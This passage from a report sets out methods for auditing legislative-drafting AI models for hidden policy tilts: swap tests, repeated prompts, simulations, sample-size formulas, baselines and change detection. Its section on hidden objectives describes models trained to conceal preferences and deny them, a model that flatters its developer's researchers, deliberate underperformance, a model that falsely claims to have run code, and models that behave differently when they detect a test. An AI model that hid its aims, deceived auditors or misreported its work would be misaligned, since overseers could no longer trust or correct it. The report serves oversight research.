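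This comparison works on a single draft, whether or not the model has a general tilt. But it can't reveal such a tilt, since one draft may put the hearing first by chance.

Software could do part of an audit. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) describes a program that compares promises made in the Greek parliament with the laws it later enacted. A model does the checking, but deciding which statements count as promises remains subjective. The landlord committee's lawyer would face the same difficulty in deciding whether "fair process" already implies a hearing before the suspension.

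### Drafting from the same instruction separately

An office can also give the same drafting instruction to several teams that work separately, randomly assigning some to use the model and the others to draft without it. The assignment is random because drafters who choose the model may differ from those who avoid it. A lawyer who doesn't know which team wrote which draft then records how each draft handles points such as the burden of proof and the hearing.

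If the hand-written drafts disagree about a point, the point was open. If nearly all the model-assisted drafts settle it the same way, that may be a model default. For example, if three of six hand-written drafts and all six model-assisted drafts put the hearing first, that would justify asking the sponsor about it. It would be only weak evidence of a default, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

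Separate drafting is good at finding omissions, because when one draft includes an exemption, it is easy to see that another lacks it. However, teams from the same office may share habits, and writing a bill twelve times takes a lot of work. One lawyer could instead spend twenty minutes sketching the main provisions before opening the model's draft.

### Working out who wins

In a simulation, the auditor writes a set of realistic disputes, including awkward ones, applies the clause to each and counts who wins and who waits. Suppose inspectors report 100 buildings as dangerous and are right about 80. Hearings always reach the correct result, 30 days after the report under Draft A and 10 days after it under Draft B.

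Under Draft A, 80 dangerous buildings keep their licences for 30 days each, or 2,400 building-days, and no owner of a safe building loses a licence. Under Draft B, 20 owners of safe buildings lose their licences for 10 days each, or 200 building-days. The auditor cannot work out how long tenants would stay in danger under Draft B because neither draft specifies whether tenants must leave after a suspension. Someone reading the clauses might miss this gap.

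The results depend on invented figures, such as the inspectors' error rate, and on which disputes the auditor chooses. If none of the disputes involves a landlord who threatens tenants, the simulation will not show that both drafts leave those tenants unprotected. The committee, not the simulation, must decide how many days without a licence are as bad as one day with dangerous wiring.

### Swapping the parties

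In a swap test, the auditor writes two instructions that differ only in who is on which side, runs both many times and compares the drafts. One might ask for a law to suspend the licences of unsafe landlords "with fair process", and the other for one to end the leases of dangerous tenants "with fair process". If landlords usually get a hearing first and tenants usually get only a notice, the model treats the two groups differently.

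A difference between the drafts may still be reasonable, because losing a home is not the same as losing rental income. The test is easier to interpret when the swap should not matter, such as when a Democratic office and a Republican office make the same request.

Swapping can also miss a tilt that affects everyone equally. In Pulvino and colleagues' experiment, an auditor who changed only the suspect's race would have passed a model that recommended charges in nearly every sound case. The researchers also warn that newer models may pick up subtler cues, such as a name that suggests a person's race. A later version could have a weaker general tilt towards prosecution but more racial bias, so an auditor would need to repeat both tests.

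### Repeating the instruction

The auditor can also run one instruction many times, reword it without changing its substance, and give it to several models. If nine drafts in ten put the burden of proof on the owner under every wording, the model has a steady default. If the proportion changes with the wording, the problem is prompt sensitivity. The experiment by Purushothama and colleagues is a good one to copy because it tried nine wordings and kept the rest of the question the same.

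Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer. Judge Newsom had asked for "the ordinary meaning" of "physically restrained". Waldon and colleagues instead asked Ministral, a small open model, what "kinds of meanings" people associate with the phrase, and its reply now included feeling held back emotionally. They also point out that software can search automatically for neutral-sounding prompts that produce a desired answer. An auditor could use the same software to test how easily such a prompt could produce the opposite draft.

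Wang and Suresh test which country's law a model assumes by leaving one point open and counting how the model fills it. Of the published designs, this is the closest to what a drafting office needs. Real requests contain more context than their short prompts, so an office should test its real instructions as well as one-line versions.

Asking a model the same question many times will not reveal a tilt that appears in every answer. Asking other models as well helps when they disagree, as they did in the experiment on breaking contracts that Vanderbilt Law School described.

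### Planting a legal flaw

An auditor can test whether a model responds to the law at all by giving it two versions of the same facts or instructions, one sound and one with an inserted defect, such as a suspension with no hearing at any stage. If the output hardly changes, the model is probably not basing it on the altered part. The auditor needs the sound version because a model that warns of constitutional problems in every bill would pass a test made up only of flawed ones.

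Grading the flaws by severity, as Pulvino and colleagues did, also shows how bad a case has to be before the model's recommendation changes. The method works well for finding plain errors, but it does not test for a preference between two lawful options, so a model could spot every planted flaw and still write Draft A each time.

### How many drafts does an audit need?

Suppose an office's present software puts the burden of proof on the citizen in 50 percent of drafts, and an auditor wants to know whether a new model does so more often. The auditor gives each model instructions that leave the burden open and codes every draft yes or no. If the true rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of drafts needed from each model is about

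n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent when the models do not differ. The 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, at 80 percent. For a rise from 50 to 60 percent, the square bracket is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 and the squared difference is 0.01, so the auditor needs about 385 drafts from each model. A rise to 55 percent takes about 1,560 from each, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

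An auditor will usually want to code more than the burden of proof. With 20 unrelated features, each tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64 percent, even if the two models behave identically. One remedy is to name the most important feature before seeing any drafts. Another is to divide the 5 percent by 20 and test each feature at 0.25 percent, which raises the sample for a ten-point difference to about 730 drafts per model. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models, calculates sample sizes and corrects for every comparison made, including those a user might prefer not to report.

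### Many drafts of one bill are not many bills

An auditor could produce 385 drafts of the landlord law in an afternoon, but they would mostly show how the model drafts that one law. The model might put the burden on the owner because the law uses the word "unsafe", and do the reverse in a bill about fishing permits.

Statisticians measure this problem with the *design effect*, which depends on the average number of drafts per bill, *n̄*, and on how alike drafts of the same bill are, *ρ*, from 0 (no more alike than drafts of different bills) to 1 (identical):

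design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Dividing the number of drafts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent drafts. With *ρ* at 0.5, 20 drafts of each of 20 bills have a design effect of 10.5, so the 400 drafts count as about 38. The 385 drafts of the landlord law count as about two, and so would a million drafts of it.

If the auditor gives both models the same bills, some of the differences between bills cancel out, so the penalty may be smaller. But more drafts of the same bills don't show how the models differ on other bills. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a way to calculate the uncertainty when test questions come in related groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups. It warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed for a 5 percent false-alarm rate may have a rate of 8 to 12 percent.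 For a drafting audit, this suggests using at least 50 bills on different subjects, with a few drafts of each.

### Compared with what?

This arithmetic doesn't show that 50 percent is the right rate. A draft must either assign the burden of proof to someone or leave that to a legal default rule, so there is no neutral draft to measure a tilt against.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat deciding what a contested term means as an exercise of power, which normally belongs to people who have to justify their choice. An auditor who declared one definition of "unsafe landlord" neutral would exercise the same power. It is more honest to name a baseline in advance and report the distance from it.

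| Baseline | What a difference from it means | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's notes | The draft departs from what the sponsor wanted | Silent on points the sponsor never considered |
| Office's earlier drafts | The model changes the office's habits | The old habits may favour someone |
| Hand-written drafts of the same bill | Using the model changes the result | Expensive, and usually few |
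| Law in force | The draft changes the present rule | The sponsor may want to change it |

An audit can reach different results on the same text depending on which of these baselines it uses. If the office has always put hearings first, Draft A shows no shift from the office's earlier drafts, but it may be far from what a sponsor who campaigned for tenants wanted. For detecting quiet normative steering, the sponsor's view is the most important baseline. If the sponsor has no view, the office can present the options and ask which one the sponsor prefers.

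An auditor could adapt Arbel and Hoffman's hidden-clause test to recent statutes. The model would draft its own version of an enacted clause it has not seen, and the auditor would tally who gains when the two versions differ. The enacted clause is no more neutral than the model's, but it can serve as the baseline because a legislature chose it.

Models can share errors, as they did in Arbel and Hoffman's test, so agreement between them is not a baseline. If an office's three models all put the hearing first, they may have learned to do so from the same statutes.

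The same problem affects grading. Reading thousands of drafts by hand is slow, so auditors often have a model do it. A grader that shares the tilt may score the tilted wording as normal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call a related risk *interpretive lock-in*. When researchers use a model's labels as the correct answers for later tests, its first reading becomes the standard for judging later ones.

A factual question such as "Who has to prove that the building is safe or dangerous?" leaves the grader less room for opinion than "Is this clause fair to tenants?" Two lawyers should also code a random sample by hand to measure the grader's mistakes. If the grader misclassifies one in ten drafts of each kind, a true rise from 50 to 60 percent will look like 50 to 58, and the auditor will need about 605 drafts per model instead of 385. Mistakes that are more common with one model's style are worse,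 because they can make the models look different when they aren't.

### Tilts that appear only on some subjects

A model might draft fairly on housing, fishing and taxes but protect software companies in bills about AI. If one bill in 200 concerns AI, a random sample of 385 would include about two such bills, too few to establish a pattern.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result is good evidence against common problems but almost no evidence against very rare ones. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of independent trials, an auditor needs 299 trials to bring the chance of seeing no misbehaviour below 5 percent. If it misbehaves in one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000.

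A well-aimed search is much more informative than ordinary prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a search exposes 90 percent of bad models and wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones. If misbehaviour occurs once in 1,000 ordinary prompts, a single clean result from that search gives as much evidence as about 4,400 such prompts with no misbehaviour. For a drafting office, aiming the search well means oversampling bills in which the vendor or the model's developer has a stake, such as those on AI liability, data and public procurement.

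The same calculation shows why an auditor should not keep rewording an instruction until a draft favours landlords. Almost any model would eventually produce such a draft, so getting one would not distinguish a tilted model from an ordinary one.

### Tests for hidden objectives

Researchers have studied deliberate steering by training models to have a secret preference and challenging auditors to find it. The largest collection of such models is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor, questioning each version and then making ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

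The auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat. It succeeded in 52 to 58 percent with tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and the auditor could, for example, supply the opening words of the target's reply. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The hardest targets had been trained on sample conversations and given the stronger training against confession. On these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

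One behaviour closely resembles a tilt in drafting. The model expressed scepticism about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation, so an office that questioned it about AI policy in general could easily have found nothing. On one version of this model, ordinary chat found the tilt in 1 of 16 runs. Tools that read the model's internal activity found it in 8 or 14 runs, depending on the tool, and two of the tools with a helper model found it in 15.

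Another hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. By analogy, a drafting model could behave differently when the prompt reveals that the user works for a legislature, so an audit should include tests that use the drafting office's usual headings and system prompt.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attempt to read hidden motives directly from a model's internal activity. One copy of the model turns another copy's activity into a short text, and a third copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a secret motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, an auditor using the method identified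 the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent using other tools. The texts sometimes contain invented details, and Anthropic recommends checking them by other methods.

In the same research, the texts contained signs that Claude had recognised a test in 26 percent of problems on a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. This is a problem for every audit in this section, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. If it does, auditors will get more reliable results from instructions that look like ordinary work.

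Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, retrain the model instead of questioning it. They show it blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let training change only a small part of the numbers it could normally adjust. A model that already has the tendency picks it up more easily. They measure this by dividing the behaviour's score after limited training by its score after full training:

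R = score after limited training / score after full training

Ordinary test prompts had not revealed that one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. With 5 percent of the adjustable numbers trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours the model was not known to have. The method also distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from an unmodified one, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model opposed to AI regulation, the examples were arguments for releasing powerful AI quickly.

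An auditor could train one copy of a drafting model on clauses that favour landlords and another on clauses that favour tenants, then compare how easily each copy learns. Nobody seems to have tried this. The auditor would first have to suspect a tilt on housing. Kane and colleagues have also not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

| Method | Access the auditor needs | Result |
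|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Same as a user | 35.5% of AuditBench runs |
| Varied prompts from a helper model | Control over how the reply starts, or over the raw text | 52–58% of AuditBench runs |
| Turning internal activity into text | The model's internal numbers | 12–15% in a different test, against under 3% |
| Limited retraining | Permission to retrain part of the model | Separated all seven AuditBench models tried |

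The percentages in different tests are not comparable. Human auditors have had mixed results too. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes two earlier contests. In one, some teams failed after tens of hours of work. In the other, auditors had to identify models that were underperforming on purpose, and they classified only one of five correctly. The paper's own method compares a model with the version it was trained from. That could suit a council whose vendor has adapted a public model, as long as the vendor hands over the adapted version.

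Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their models, each trained for one narrow behaviour, may be easier to audit than a model whose tendency arose by accident. Most tilts in legal drafting would probably be accidental.

### When the vendor changes the model

An audit applies to the model the auditor tested, and vendors can replace a model without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on the social media site X received a modified system prompt. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

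One program detects changes to a model by sending it the single letter "x", asking for one token in reply, and recording the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the program compares averages over several requests. It checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one service would cost about 14 cents a year.

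Only 23 percent of the accessible services on a large marketplace reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method for the rest that searches for prompts where a tiny change in the model visibly changes the output. Neither method can show what changed or whom the change favours. A change in the probabilities could come from new hardware as easily as from a new preference, so an office would use it as a signal to repeat the audit.

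### Keeping records

Waldon and colleagues offer a five-point checklist for lawyers and judges who use models, and most of it applies to drafting:

1. Use open models and interfaces.
2. Record the settings.
3. Use several models and several prompts.
4. Verify specific claims independently.
5. Bring in experts on the subject.

Their main reason for the first point is that the losing side cannot test a closed model under the same conditions the judge used, because the company may have retrained it since. Knowing the date of the judge's question is not enough to recover the old version.

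The record should include the model's exact name and version, the date and interface, the temperature, and every prompt and reply in full. Waldon and colleagues add the maximum output length. This matters in drafting because a bill with exemptions and an appeal procedure may not fit within a limit of, say, 300 words, so the software setting would favor a shorter bill. They also recommend starting from a blank session, because earlier conversations can influence a reply.

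Pulvino and colleagues want developers and independent researchers to test models on specific legal tasks and disclose the risks they find. Companies that sell legal software should document which general model their product runs on and how far they have customised it. Lawyers should vary their prompts to see how much the answers change, and the American Bar Association should consider requiring them to tell the court and the other side when they have used AI. Such a rule would push vendors to keep an audit trail of prompts and answers, which researchers could later use as test data.

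Keeping records is the cheapest of these measures and makes most of the others possible, but someone has to examine the records to detect a tilt. A reviewer could learn from a complete log of Draft A that the model chose whether the hearing came before or after the suspension, but only if the reviewer checked who made that choice.

### What an office can do, and what it cannot

Researchers have applied parts of these methods to legal tasks, but no one seems to have published an audit of the value choices in bills drafted by a model.

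| Audit | Closest published use | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing what the draft added | Greek promises compared with enacted laws | Drafting office, for every bill |
| Separate drafting | None found for bills | Office for a few important bills; outside auditor for a proper sample |
| Simulating who wins | None found for model-drafted bills | Drafting office, with people who know the field |
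| Swapping the parties | Charging memos, by Pulvino and colleagues | Office on a small scale; outside auditor for reliable rates |
| Repeating the instruction | Insurance clauses, by Purushothama and colleagues | Office on a small scale; outside auditor for reliable rates |
| Planting a flaw | Charging memos, by Pulvino and colleagues | Outside auditor, before the office buys the software |
| Testing for hidden objectives | Models trained to have a secret | Outside auditor with the vendor's cooperation |

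For an ordinary bill, the office could record the sponsor's decisions before anyone uses the model, then have it write five or ten drafts. A lawyer would list the points on which the drafts differ or go beyond the instruction, check the list against the office's standing questions, and work through a handful of disputes. This might take an hour or two for a short bill. The sponsor would then get a page of choices with the draft, and the office would save the prompts, settings and answers in the bill's file.

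This routine can show the sponsor a choice, but it cannot establish how often the model favours landlords across all the bills it drafts. An office with a deadline cannot run that test, which takes dozens of bills, hundreds of drafts and people to classify the drafts without knowing which model wrote each one. A city council also has little power to make a large vendor reveal its system prompt or let anyone examine the model's internal numbers. Several parliaments and councils could share the cost of one auditor and use their contracts to require the necessary access and notice of any change to the model.
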